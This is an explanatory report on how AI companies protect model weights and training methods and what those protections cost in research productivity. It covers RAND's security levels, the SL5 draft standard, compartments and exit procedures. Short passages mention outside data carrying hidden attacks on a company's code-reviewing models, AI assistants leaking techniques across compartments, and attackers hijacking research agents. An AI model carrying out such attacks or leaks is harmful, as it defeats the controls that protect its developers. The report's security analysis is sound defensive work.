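Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S chips, which have 46 gigabytes of memory, with three openly available models of 8 billion to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They found no measurable delay in the models' answers. Loading took 9.1 seconds longer for the smallest model and 35.5 seconds longer for the largest, and they estimated that loading generally takes about 1.1 extra seconds per gigabyte. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model would take an extra 37 minutes to load through a single connection, but large models load onto many chips at the same time.

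They also tried to steal the models. They reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of weights in about eight hours from a copy of an unprotected chip's memory. With CloakLM running, they could not reassemble even a 64-megabyte model in that time. Copying 48 gigabytes took over eight minutes with the dummy traffic, up from about 45 seconds without it.

The results are promising but narrow. The test models were far smaller than a leading company's, and a thief who knew about CloakLM might devise a better attack than the existing ones the researchers adapted. They also only simulated one of the attacks, which would have required special hardware to intercept data between the chip and the computer. Most importantly, CloakLM protects the weights only if the computer running the model is trustworthy, because an attacker who controls that computer can look up where each piece of the weights is. Confidential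 computing is meant to deal with an untrustworthy computer, so a company could reasonably use both.

### Isolated networks

An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the internet or to the company's other networks, so no one can log in to it remotely or transmit the weights out of it.

People still carry things in and out of isolated networks. RAND cites cases in which malicious software crossed into them on USB drives, and laboratory experiments in which isolated computers leaked data through sound or radio waves. Such leaks can reveal a password or an encryption key, but they are usually far too slow to transmit terabytes of weights. The greater danger to weights is someone who can walk out with a storage drive.

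Isolating a network slows everyone who works on it. Researchers can use a web page, a new software library or an outside AI assistant only after someone has checked a copy and brought it in. Anthropic has said it may eventually have to move its weights to isolated networks, and that its egress limits are a step towards this.

### What Anthropic's measures were meant to stop

Anthropic tightened security around its model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model might help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model needed the extra security. The new measures, called the ASL-3 Security Standard, added more than 100 controls, including approval by a second person, lists of permitted software and limits on outbound data.

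Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security measures to protect weights against criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, and broad state attacks that do not single out the company. It did not aim to stop states that target Anthropic specifically, or what it calls sophisticated insiders. The second group is broad, because it includes anyone who has access to systems that process weights, or who can request it, whatever their technical skill. It therefore includes the people who use the second-person approval system. Approval makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim that it was enough to stop them. RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, makes no such exception for insiders.

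According to the report, about 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related jobs, just above the 5 percent minimum the company had expected to need. Outside companies that host its models had to adopt equivalent protection. Anthropic also acknowledged that its controls still had exceptions and workarounds, which it planned to reduce.

Little public evidence has since emerged about how well the measures work. Cathedral's intrusion in October 2026 exposed no weights, according to Anthropic, but nothing in the public accounts shows that Cathedral's agents tried to take any, so it was hardly a test.

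### From SL3 to SL5

The same safeguards become much stricter at higher security levels. The table shows some of the main changes between levels in RAND's 2024 version of the scale.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central servers with restricted access | Isolated storage, with a cap on outgoing data built into the hardware | Completely isolated network, except for models that serve customers |
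| Access | Through software that makes copying difficult, with approval by several people | Through specialised hardware | Under supervision for everyone |
| Weights in use | Constant automatic monitoring for unusual activity | Confidential computing, when available | Extra protection against leaks through signals such as timing |
| Premises | Guards or locks at all times, with searches for hidden devices | More guards, and no personal devices near the servers | Still more guards, with rigorous inspections of equipment |
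| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The layers are there because attackers at these levels may know of software flaws that nobody else has discovered. If, for illustration, an attacker had a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25 percent with two layers, 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. This holds only if the layers are independent. An administrator with the keys to four of them could defeat all four at once.

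At SL4, a company has to build its most important protections into hardware rather than rely on software alone, which may mean changing how it sets up data centres. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but their views on the top of the scale ranged from believing that SL3 would stop every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

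The 2026 draft standard is meant to change that. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The group wants companies to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first version, dated March 2026, covers only what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings and suitable chips.

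Thiergart and colleagues propose an isolated network containing even more isolated areas called weight enclaves. All work that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights takes place in an enclave, including training, answering requests and studying the model's internal workings. Only software that the company has tested and signed may run there. Researchers may not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, so they would have to get each new program approved before trying it. In the wider isolated network, people and AI models can still experiment with unreviewed code in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

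A hardware cap limits how much data can leave each enclave. The draft gives no figure for the cap because the right one depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker. A company can stay under the cap by sending less, for example by leaving out the model's written reasoning and sending only the final answer.

Each enclave has to be in a single building, with no network connection to any other enclave. Data too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. A courier who takes six hours to carry 2 terabytes between two sites moves data about 740 times as fast as a connection of 1 megabit a second, so the drives need guarding as closely as the servers. These limits would still be a serious obstacle for companies that train one model across several data centres, because the chips normally exchange results continually. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might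 work with one exchange of drives a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that training across sites may not be feasible.

The buildings resemble those where governments handle secret intelligence. They have interlocking doors, shielding against radio signals, and no windows unless safety rules require them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden inside. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times, and one of them must escort any visitor or less trusted employee. Two people must approve operations on the weights, as at Anthropic, but at least one of them must hold the highest clearance.

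Several parts of the plan may not work. Suitable chips may not arrive in time, and private companies may be unable to vet staff thoroughly without government help. Data from outside may also contain hidden attacks on the company's models, including the models that review its code. The draft requires the company to hold such data in a separate area until it has been screened, but no known screening method is reliable against a sophisticated attacker.

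Serving customers is the hardest commercial problem. The draft forbids any connection between the isolated network and the outside world, so a model inside it cannot answer the public over the internet. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at all at SL5. The draft is mainly intended for a company whose AI does most of its research and whose model is worth more used internally than sold. A company that still depends on customers could keep its newest model at SL5 and sell access to an older one on less protected servers, but it would give up any revenue from selling access to the newest one.

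## How companies guard training methods

Central servers and egress limits help protect model weights but do little for a training method, which is small and exists in many places at once. Someone may be able to steal it just by looking at a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which testers tried to collect sensitive information by sight at 46 companies in eight countries. The testers succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and 49 percent of attempts took less than 15 minutes. 3M, which sponsored the experiment, sells privacy filters for screens, but even a much lower success rate would be a problem for a secret this small.

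Software that checks outgoing data can recognise a copied file, but not a training method that an employee explains in their own words.

A company has to secure many laptops, accounts and meeting rooms, and reduce the number of places and people that hold each method. It usually does the latter through compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the information their work needs. RAND's experts disagreed on many other points, but they strongly agreed that protecting training methods depends on compartmentalisation.

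Compartments lower the chance of a leak, because fewer people know each method. They can also limit how much one leak reveals, if the company can split the secret. *Commentary on the Governance and Management of Trade Secrets* (2023), from the Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, describes companies that spread one secret over several documents, or hire several engineering firms to build a factory so that no firm knows the whole process.

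Suppose the example lab divided its method into five parts and gave each part to a different group of 200 researchers. If each researcher had the same invented 0.05 percent chance of leaking their part in a year, the chance that at least one part leaks would still be 39 percent, because all 1,000 people still know something. But the chance that all five parts leak in the same year would be only about 1 in 130,000, if the leaks were independent. A company can split a long training pipeline this way, but it can't usefully split a trick that takes three lines of code.

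### Five levels of protection

RAND's security levels for training methods are cumulative, so each includes the measures below it.

At SL1, a company has ordinary cybersecurity and confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover training methods. It has no compartments, so anyone who can log in can read any method, and one stolen password may expose them all.

At SL2, managers and team leaders also limit sensitive results to people whose work requires them, and anyone who wants wider access has to justify it. The company manages and encrypts the phones and laptops staff use for this work, and trains researchers to recognise people who may be trying to get secrets out of them. The burden is small, since researchers mostly just have to ask for things they could once look up. But the system depends on managers' judgement, and a manager facing a deadline may share too much.

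At SL3, these habits become formal compartments. Each has a code name that reveals nothing about its contents, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. The login system enforces the list, and other software records what moves between compartments. Researchers must not use personal devices or USB drives for this work, and they must lock away papers when they leave their desks. They may also be unable to take screenshots or paste text into another program.

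A company at SL3 also uses software that tracks which files each employee normally opens and alerts the security team when the pattern changes. A spy collecting material from other projects may set off an alert, but so may a curious researcher, and some researchers will probably stop looking at other teams' work to avoid questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare the constraints at this level to those defence contractors already accept.

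SL4 is meant to stop most foreign intelligence operations, including those that place a spy on the staff. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an administrator with full control of one cannot read another. Two people must act together to open the most sensitive methods. The production computers that use these methods are not connected to the internet, and the operating system tags every file made from restricted material and blocks its export. Staff leave their phones outside secure areas and may have their bags searched on the way out.

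The rules at SL4 also affect employees' private lives. Staff need approval for foreign travel, especially to countries where they might be targets. Those with access to the most sensitive methods must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. The company reviews papers and social media posts that might touch on its methods, and allows remote work only from approved offices. Some staff must take holidays so that the people covering for them can notice any misuse.

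One SL4 measure is to plant slightly altered versions of a training recipe, so that the company can trace a leaked copy to whoever had it. This could directly damage research, so someone has to make sure that no researcher wastes an expensive training run on the altered settings.

SL5 goes further by allowing only people with a government security clearance, or an equivalent check, to work on the most sensitive methods. All of them must be cleared under the same country's system, so a company with an international staff would have to exclude many of its researchers. Nobody may work on these methods remotely, and the company may require staff to live on or beside the site. These rules allow no exceptions, even when a system fails.

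Nobody at SL5 may belong to two of the top compartments at once, and anyone who moves between them may have to wait through a cooling-off period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this rule particularly hard on AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. It would also make it hard for any senior scientist to judge the company's research as a whole.

### One researcher's request

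Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how compartments work in practice through a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, whose team at an AI company is deciding which training data to prioritise. Another team has developed a recipe that trains models with much less computing than competitors need. To help make the decision, Chen needs to know how the recipe's savings depend on the mix of data.

With no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At SL1, the company's systems are better secured, but she can still read the whole recipe in the other team's repository. From SL2 upwards, she never sees the recipe itself.

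| | SL2 | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the request | Her manager asks the other team's leader | The owner of the other compartment has to approve it | An office whose staff may not see technical content passes it on |
| Who prepares the answer | The team leader | A researcher in that compartment, who leaves out the techniques and settings | Two researchers, whose summary a security officer then reviews |
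| How it reaches her | The team leader shares it | A recorded channel, which alerts security because this is the first transfer between the two compartments | Two people bring it on a portable drive to a handover point, and someone wipes the drive afterwards |
| People involved, at least | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The count in the last row includes Chen and, at SL3, someone to check the alert, assuming nobody fills two roles. At SL4, two people approve the request, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked.

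Chen gets much the same summary of how the savings vary with the data at SL2, SL3 and SL5, but the levels differ in how hard it is to get and follow up. If the summary raises another question, she can return to the team leader at SL2. At SL5 she doesn't know who works in the other compartment and has to repeat the whole procedure. She also has to know what to ask, whereas a colleague who could see both teams' work might have noticed a problem that neither team thought to ask about.

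Invented figures can illustrate how the cost of these requests adds up. Suppose each of the example lab's 1,000 researchers makes one request a month, and each request takes two hours of other people's time at SL2 and 20 hours at SL5. At $500 an hour, the lab would spend $12 million a year on requests at SL2 and $120 million at SL5, not counting the time researchers spend waiting.

In return, an attacker who takes over every computer in Chen's compartment gets only a summary of the recipe. At SL5 the attacker would need a separate operation against the other compartment, such as recruiting one of its staff, because no network connects the two.

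### AI tools that cross compartments

An AI coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase can bypass restrictions on which teams can see which code. If an engineer asks it to speed up a training script, it may use a technique from another team's closed repository, and both the engineer and the security team may fail to notice.

How hard it is to stop an AI assistant from revealing a technique depends on how the assistant learned it. If the assistant searches the company's code each time someone asks a question, the company can limit the search to files that person may open. If the company trained the assistant on the code, the technique may be in the assistant's weights, where file permissions have no effect. From SL2 upwards, RAND's scheme therefore has companies review any use of sensitive methods as training data and keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary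 as the methods. A company that follows this strictly needs either a separate model for each compartment or a shared model that hasn't learned the company's best methods.

*OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Mediafax article relaying a Reuters investigation from November 2026, reports that OpenAI kept much of its code in one shared repository, where employees with access could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some research documents were also available on GitHub and Slack. Insiders had worried about this exposure for years, but AI agents made it more serious because they can quickly search large amounts of material and pick out what matters.

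The OpenAI engineer arrested in October allegedly used an internal AI tool to look up executives' trips to Saudi Arabia, according to court documents. He has pleaded not guilty. An insider could also use this kind of tool to find a valuable training method without knowing where to look.

At SL4, companies also ban AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers, because any request may send code to that company. A leading AI developer can comply more easily than most businesses because it can run its own models on its own computers, but its staff lose access to any competitor's model that is better at the task. If the developer also confines each assistant to a single compartment, an assistant that sees only one team's experiments cannot point out that another team has already solved the same problem.

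The more research AI does, the more such limits cost. Suppose AI tools do half of the example lab's research, work that would otherwise take $1 billion of researchers' time a year. If confining the tools to compartments made them 10 percent less useful, the lab would lose $100 million worth of research a year. If the tools did only a tenth as much work, the same restriction would cost $10 million a year. These figures are also invented, and the 10 percent is the hardest to estimate.

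AI tools may also make strict compartments more practical, because a company that automates its research needs fewer people on each project. Dean expected automation to help a leading US company cut the number of staff with access to its latest methods to around 100 by the end of 2027. Fewer people could then leak the methods, but anyone who gained control of the company's research agents could reach whatever the agents can read.

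### Employees who leave

Compartments limit what employees learn, but employees who resign keep what they know. The cheapest precaution is a confidentiality agreement, which mainly helps honest people who are unsure what they may discuss. The Sedona Conference calls such contracts typically necessary but not always sufficient. It cites an American case in which the court found a company's precautions inadequate partly because it had never told employees what it considered confidential. If a company marks everything confidential, staff cannot tell which information it really wants to protect, so an agreement for one named compartment is clearer.

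*Best Practices for Employers in Trade Secret Litigations*, from the law firm Proskauer, recommends blocking an employee's use of portable drives, upload services and external email as soon as they give notice. For people with access to important secrets, it also suggests monitoring their email and checking what they have opened, copied or printed. At an exit interview, the employer collects devices and reminds the employee of their obligations, and it may also write to the next employer. These steps take a few hours per departure. They come too late if the employee copied the files before resigning, so the company also needs records from the preceding weeks.

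Exit procedures matter most where employers cannot restrict where employees work next. The Sedona Conference lists California, Oklahoma and North Dakota as states that prohibited non-compete agreements with departing employees as of 2023. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban these agreements nationally, but a Texas court blocked its rule in 2024 before it took effect. Where the agreements are lawful, courts are more likely to enforce them if they are reasonably limited in duration, territory and the work they cover, though an agreement that is too narrow may protect very little.

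A company can also keep departing employees on the payroll during a notice period, often called garden leave, in which they stop working but don't start at a competitor. *Garden Leave Provisions in Employment Agreements* (Steinmeyer and Rasnick, 2018) discusses this as an alternative or a companion to a non-compete clause. During the leave, employees learn nothing new about the company's methods, and what they already know loses value.

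Six months of garden leave would cost the example lab $500,000 per researcher. Using the invented figures from earlier, the lab loses $430 million on average if a rival learns its method today. If the rival learns it six months later, the expected loss is 600 × e^(−8/6), or about $158 million, because others will probably have found the method by then. The leave therefore saves an average of $272 million if the researcher would otherwise have passed the method on, and it pays for itself if the chance of that is above about 0.2 percent. If rivals would find the method within a month on average, the leave saves at most $14 million, and the chance would have to be nearly 4 percent.

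The calculation assumes that the researcher says nothing during the leave and that the lab can make them take it. In California, a lab can offer to keep paying someone, but it generally cannot stop them from resigning at once to join a rival. Google DeepMind has more freedom in Britain. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's AI staff there had paid non-compete terms of up to a year.

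Higher pay, or shares that employees forfeit if they leave early, may persuade them to stay. Raising pay only to protect secrets is expensive, and it does little to prevent careless talk. If a 10 percent rise for all 1,000 researchers at the example lab reduced departures from 100 a year to 80 (invented figures), each departure prevented would cost $5 million, ten times as much as garden leave. The lab would also keep those 20 people's work, which may well be the better reason to raise pay.

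### Secrecy inside AI companies

OpenAI has the best-documented system of compartments, which its staff call "information tenting". During development of the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, employees could discuss the project only with colleagues who also had clearance for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless an internet connection was explicitly approved, and introduced biometric access controls. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the company vetted staff more closely. Tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, as City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports, but nobody has published a measurement of the delay. These accounts draw on the same Financial Times report, so they don't confirm one another.

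Reuters's later reporting on the shared repository indicates that the tents covered only part of the company's work. OpenAI says that its most sensitive projects are in separate, restricted systems and that the repository contains neither its model weights nor all of its critical information. Its defences therefore seem to combine measures from several of RAND's levels. Mediafax also reports that in August 2026 OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to work on security infrastructure. That would divert many skilled staff, but the figure comes from a single source.

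AI companies have also become more reluctant to publish. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, architecture and training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to wait six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic. If a method goes out of date quickly, publishing it after that delay may give competitors little of value.

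Companies may also be reluctant to publish findings that contain no trade secrets, because the findings could embarrass them even if they would not help a competitor train a model. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* cites a Wired report that OpenAI had grown more guarded about research into AI's possible harm to the economy, and that at least two employees left partly for that reason.

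Secrecy also affects outside safety research. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal story. Security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with the outside researcher.

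The three researchers dispute OpenAI's account, saying that the company never told them in writing which information they had mishandled, and that they had raised concerns about new designs that might make AI systems harder to understand or control. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But a design can be both a trade secret and a safety concern, and in that case a rule that protects the secret also keeps outside experts from examining the concern.

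Anthropic has tried to restrict information by subject. In October 2026 it agreed to give staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, much the same access as its own employees, including office space and internal tools. Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's staff, except in categories such as model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak.

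## Measuring what security costs in productivity

The productivity cost of a security measure is the research output a company loses because the measure takes time, causes waiting or blocks the sharing of ideas. An AI company's accounts include guards, software and the salaries of security staff, but not the output lost to approvals, compartments and exit procedures. For example, they leave out an experiment that started a day late, or a result that a researcher never mentioned to someone in another compartment.

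The table divides the total cost into seven kinds, because each calls for a different method of measurement.

| Kind of cost | Example | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | Guards, software, security staff | Accounts | Some of the spending also serves other purposes |
| Time on the procedure | Filling in an access request | System logs, timed samples | Logs miss the preparation |
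| Waiting | A training run cannot start without approval | Times of request and approval, records of idle chips | Researchers may do other useful work meanwhile |
| Interrupted work | Losing a train of thought during a login | Diaries, interviews | People judge their own lost time badly |
| Ideas not shared | A team repeats an experiment that failed elsewhere in the company | Reviews of duplicated work, comparisons between teams | A conversation that never happened leaves no record |
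| Workarounds | A private copy of a restricted file | Searches for stray copies, anonymous surveys | People hide them |
| Staff who leave or decline to join | A scientist prefers a university where she can publish | Exit interviews, surveys of candidates who refuse offers | Most people have several reasons |

Direct spending is the easiest cost to find, though it often protects many secrets at once. WIPO points out that the same cameras and computer controls can cover all of them, so adding one more secret may cost little. It also suggests that good training may be the most cost-effective measure. Training looks especially cheap in the accounts because they leave out attendees' time. A two-hour course for all 1,000 researchers at the example lab would cost $1 million in their time.

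### Time and waiting

A company can get most waiting times from its own systems, which record when someone requests access and when the answer comes. These delays grow quickly when approvers are busy. Suppose requests arrive at random and each takes an approver 10 minutes on average. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the average time from request to decision is 10 minutes divided by the share of the day the approver is free. That is 20 minutes if the approver is busy half the time, 50 minutes at 80 percent and 200 minutes at 95 percent. A company that hires just enough approvers will therefore keep its researchers waiting, and AI agents that send requests around the clock would make the queue longer. WIPO recommends a separate, faster procedure for urgent decisions about trade secrets.

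Waiting costs less than the full value of the researcher's lost hours if the researcher has other useful work to do, but it can cost far more if chips stand idle. The example lab's hypothetical computing budget of $5 billion a year comes to about $570,000 an hour. If a training run on a tenth of its chips had to wait six hours at night for an approval, the lab would lose about $340,000 of computing, equal to the cost of nearly 700 hours of a researcher's time.

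### Interrupted work

Logs record how long a login takes but not how long someone needs to get back to what they were doing. Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Authentication Diary Study* by asking employees of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write down every login during one 24-hour period. A companion paper, *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014), reports that 25 people volunteered, 23 handed in diaries and 22 gave an hour-long interview afterwards. At least 16 of them were researchers.

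The diaries recorded 528 logins, an average of 23 per person, ranging from 4 to 40. Of these, 48 had problems, half of them typing errors. Sasse and colleagues also added up standard times for each keystroke and mental step, and estimated that logging in with a username and password took 10 seconds, or about 4 seconds with a password manager.

Twenty-three logins at 10 seconds each take less than four minutes a day. If the example lab's researchers logged in that often on 240 working days a year, the time would cost $7.7 million.

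In the interviews, people complained more about the effect on their other work. Their computers locked after 15 minutes of inactivity, and one participant said he had to keep a timer in his head so he would go back and press a key. Another needed a code from a device in her bag, met a colleague in the hallway on the way to fetch it, and came back with only a vague idea of the message she had meant to write.

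Sasse and colleagues cite research suggesting that switching tasks can impair concentration for the next 20 to 30 minutes. The average login must take away less than 20 minutes of work, because 23 logins would otherwise use up nearly the whole working day. If one login in ten took away 10 minutes of concentration (an invented figure), the loss would be 23 minutes a day, worth $46 million a year at the example lab, or six times the cost of the logins themselves. Most of the estimate would then depend on how much concentration is lost after a login, which nobody in the study measured.

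The diaries are also limited to one day at one agency, and the participants were volunteers. Some were unsure what to record. One wrote down unlocking his car, while many left out logins at home, so Steves and colleagues suspect that the true number is higher. Still, a diary is more reliable than memory. Several participants found that they had logged in less often than they expected, so a survey that relied on recall might have exaggerated the burden. In *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, Mare, Baker and Gummeson later used a wearable digital diary with 26 people and found that a quarter of their authentications involved physical objects such as car keys.

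The count of 23 is probably a poor guide to an AI company today, since security keys and single sign-on have replaced many typed passwords. The interruptions are more relevant, because a request to use another team's results takes longer than a login, and the researcher usually makes it in the middle of a difficult problem.

### Testing a measure on some teams first

A company can test whether a security measure slows research by introducing it in stages. It picks half its teams at random, applies the measure to them first, and compares their output with that of the other teams over the following months.

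The trouble is that research output varies a great deal for other reasons. Suppose the example lab has 100 teams of ten people, and that their output over the trial has a standard deviation of 30 percent of the average (an invented figure). The difference between the two groups of 50 teams then has a standard error of 6 percentage points:

0.30 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.06

This noise would hide a real loss of 4 percent. The lab would need about 1,800 teams to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Comparing each team with its own past record would reduce that number, but 100 teams would be enough only if the record predicted the team's output almost perfectly.

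A trial is more useful for outcomes that vary less, such as the hours between planning an experiment and starting it. Even then, teams without the new security measure may also slow down because they have to wait for help from teams that have it, so the difference between the groups may understate the cost.

For the same reason, a company's impression that nothing has slowed down is weak evidence. Anthropic reported no significant loss of engineering speed from its 2025 safeguards but published no measurements. Its engineers may have lost almost no time, or they may have lost several percent without anyone being able to tell.

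### The price of a minute

A security task that takes a minute can cost more than the crime it is meant to prevent, though it may seem free to whoever introduces it. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) valued the time of the roughly 180 million adults then online in the United States at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. At that rate, one minute a day from each of them came to $15.9 billion a year. Phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords, took about $60 million a year from American victims, by an estimate Herley had helped to make. If everyone had spent that minute checking web addresses, the effort would have cost about 265 times as much as the thefts.

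Herley tests a security precaution by multiplying the harm from an attack by the reduction in its probability, and comparing the result with the effort required of all users. If an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, a precaution that stops it completely is worth about one second a day of each user's time.

The comparison may understate the value of the precautions. Criminals took the $60 million while many people were already being careful, and they might have taken much more if nobody had been. Banks usually refund money stolen from an account, so a careful customer gains little from the effort, but an AI company pays for its researchers' time and also bears the loss if a secret leaks. One leak can cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Herley's conclusion that people are right to ignore most security advice therefore doesn't carry over to an AI company,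 but the same arithmetic applies to its researchers' time. At the example lab, a minute a day from 1,000 researchers over 240 days is 4,000 hours, or $2 million a year.

The department that sets a security rule rarely pays for the time employees spend following it. Herley compares the result to villagers overgrazing a common pasture, because each new rule may be reasonable while the total exceeds what people can manage. A company can guard against this by adding up the minutes that all its rules take, not just the latest one.

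### When people stop complying

Employees also weigh the effort of following a rule against its benefit to them. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and found that the burdens and benefits each person experienced or expected mattered most in whether they followed security policies. They concluded that compliance falls once people reach a limit, which they called the compliance budget, and argued that a company should spend this budget on the rules that matter most. According to Herley's summary of the study, staff routinely ignored orders to encrypt sensitive data on laptops and portable drives.

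*Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also traced broken rules to a perceived conflict between security and productive work. Interviews like these can explain why people break rules, but not how many minutes of inconvenience they will accept before they do. That limit probably differs between a bank clerk and a research scientist, and probably also depends on whether the rule seems sensible.

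People can also avoid a procedure without breaking any rule. Some of the NIST employees refused an agency laptop because its encrypted drive meant logging in twice. Nobody could then reach them on business trips, and colleagues sometimes waited several days for an answer. Others put off working on an idea they had at home until they had at least half an hour free, because a shorter session wasn't worth the login. Avoiding the login saves the employee time, so a log of that employee's hours would not show the delays to colleagues.

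This kind of avoidance can create new risks, as when staff bypass the locked-up customer database in WIPO's example. The access log alone makes the system seem to work perfectly, because few people open the database and all of them have permission. The log doesn't record the staff who go without the data or who get some of it through a workaround. At an AI company, a researcher who had to request another team's training results every time might keep a private copy after the first approval.

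An invented example shows how many workarounds it takes to cancel out the benefit of a rule. Suppose an approval rule halves the chance of a leak through people who follow it but triples the chance through people who work around it. If a share w of the staff work around it, the average risk, as a multiple of what it was before the rule, is:

0.5 × (1 − w) + 3 × w

Leaks are as likely as before the rule when w, the share of researchers who work around it, is 20 percent. Above that share, leaks become more likely than before, and the company still pays for all the time the other researchers spend on approvals.

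WIPO advises companies to talk to the people who will use a procedure before choosing it, and to keep the rules simple, typically with no more than two or three levels of confidentiality. It also accepts that a company may open an engineering database to all its engineers, because their collaboration is worth more than the extra security. To look for signs that employees are working around the rules, a company can compare the number of people who open a restricted resource with the number whose work should require it. If far fewer people open it than should need it, the company has reason to ask the rest, preferably in an anonymous survey, how they manage without it.

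### Secrecy and the flow of ideas

The productivity lost when people don't share ideas is the hardest cost to measure. Some of the best evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US government imposed secrecy on a large scale and later lifted much of it.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied more than 11,000 patent applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic materials, that the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep secret. An inventor under such an order could not get a patent or tell anyone about the invention without permission. Inventors who broke an order could go to prison for up to two years. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

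Most secrecy orders ended at the same time, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret inventions with others from the same year and technical field, and counted how often later patents cited them. Among secret inventions by people without government research contracts, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the difference between those years among inventions that were not secret. The gap was clearest in citations from patents filed three to four years after the original invention, and it later faded. Secrecy seems to have held back follow-on work for a few years without causing the ideas to be lost permanently.

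Firms that received many secrecy orders also tended to move their patenting out of the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those without government contracts reacted most. Patent records cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross also found that the orders were effective at keeping inventions secret, since new technical terms from the secret applications became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only after secrecy ended.

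Some of this doesn't apply to an AI company. The wartime orders prevented firms from patenting their inventions and could keep them from selling them, whereas a company that chooses to keep a training method secret can still profit from it. Gross found no effect on how often firms cited their own secret inventions, presumably because they could keep building on what they already knew. He also detected no effect on the inventions of government research contractors, who could ask for permission to share them with military suppliers, among others. Secrecy towards outsiders may therefore do fairly little harm to a company's own research.

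Compartments keep a company's own employees from building on each other's ideas. The best-known example of compartmentalization is the Manhattan Project, where, according to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed for their own jobs. Scientists objected, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, insisted on weekly colloquia where its leading scientists could discuss problems freely.

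The physicist Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* gives a striking example of how much compartmentalization can slow work. Feynman took over a group of young army engineers who had been running bomb calculations on IBM punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose of the work, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman recalled that the engineers began to work at night without supervision and invented better procedures.

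Other things changed at the same time. Feynman replaced a leader who, by his account, had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he no longer supervised anyone. The group also learned to run two or three problems at once by giving each a different colour of card. If it ran three at a time, each problem took about a month, so running them together accounts for a factor of three and everything else for another factor of three. Lifting the secrecy may also have contributed to the gain from running problems together, if people who understood the work were better at finding such tricks.

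Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a smaller improvement, from three months per calculation to less than three weeks, and presents it as an example of ingenuity. In *Feynman and the Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) warns that Feynman told his wartime stories partly for laughs and partly to impress. The ninefold figure is therefore a poor guide to what an AI company would gain by reducing compartmentalization, especially because AI researchers already know what their work is for.

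Feynman's other example is about safety at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project purified uranium. The staff there did not know how the bomb worked. They kept failing to measure the uranium's purity correctly from written instructions, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting from Los Alamos. At the plant, he saw workers moving uranium in water. The army had worked out how much uranium a bomb would need and assumed that smaller amounts were safe, but water slows neutrons and makes a dangerous chain reaction possible with far less. An officer wanted Feynman to give the plant a list of rules without explaining the physics. Feynman refused, and after five minutes' thought a colonel agreed to let him explain it.

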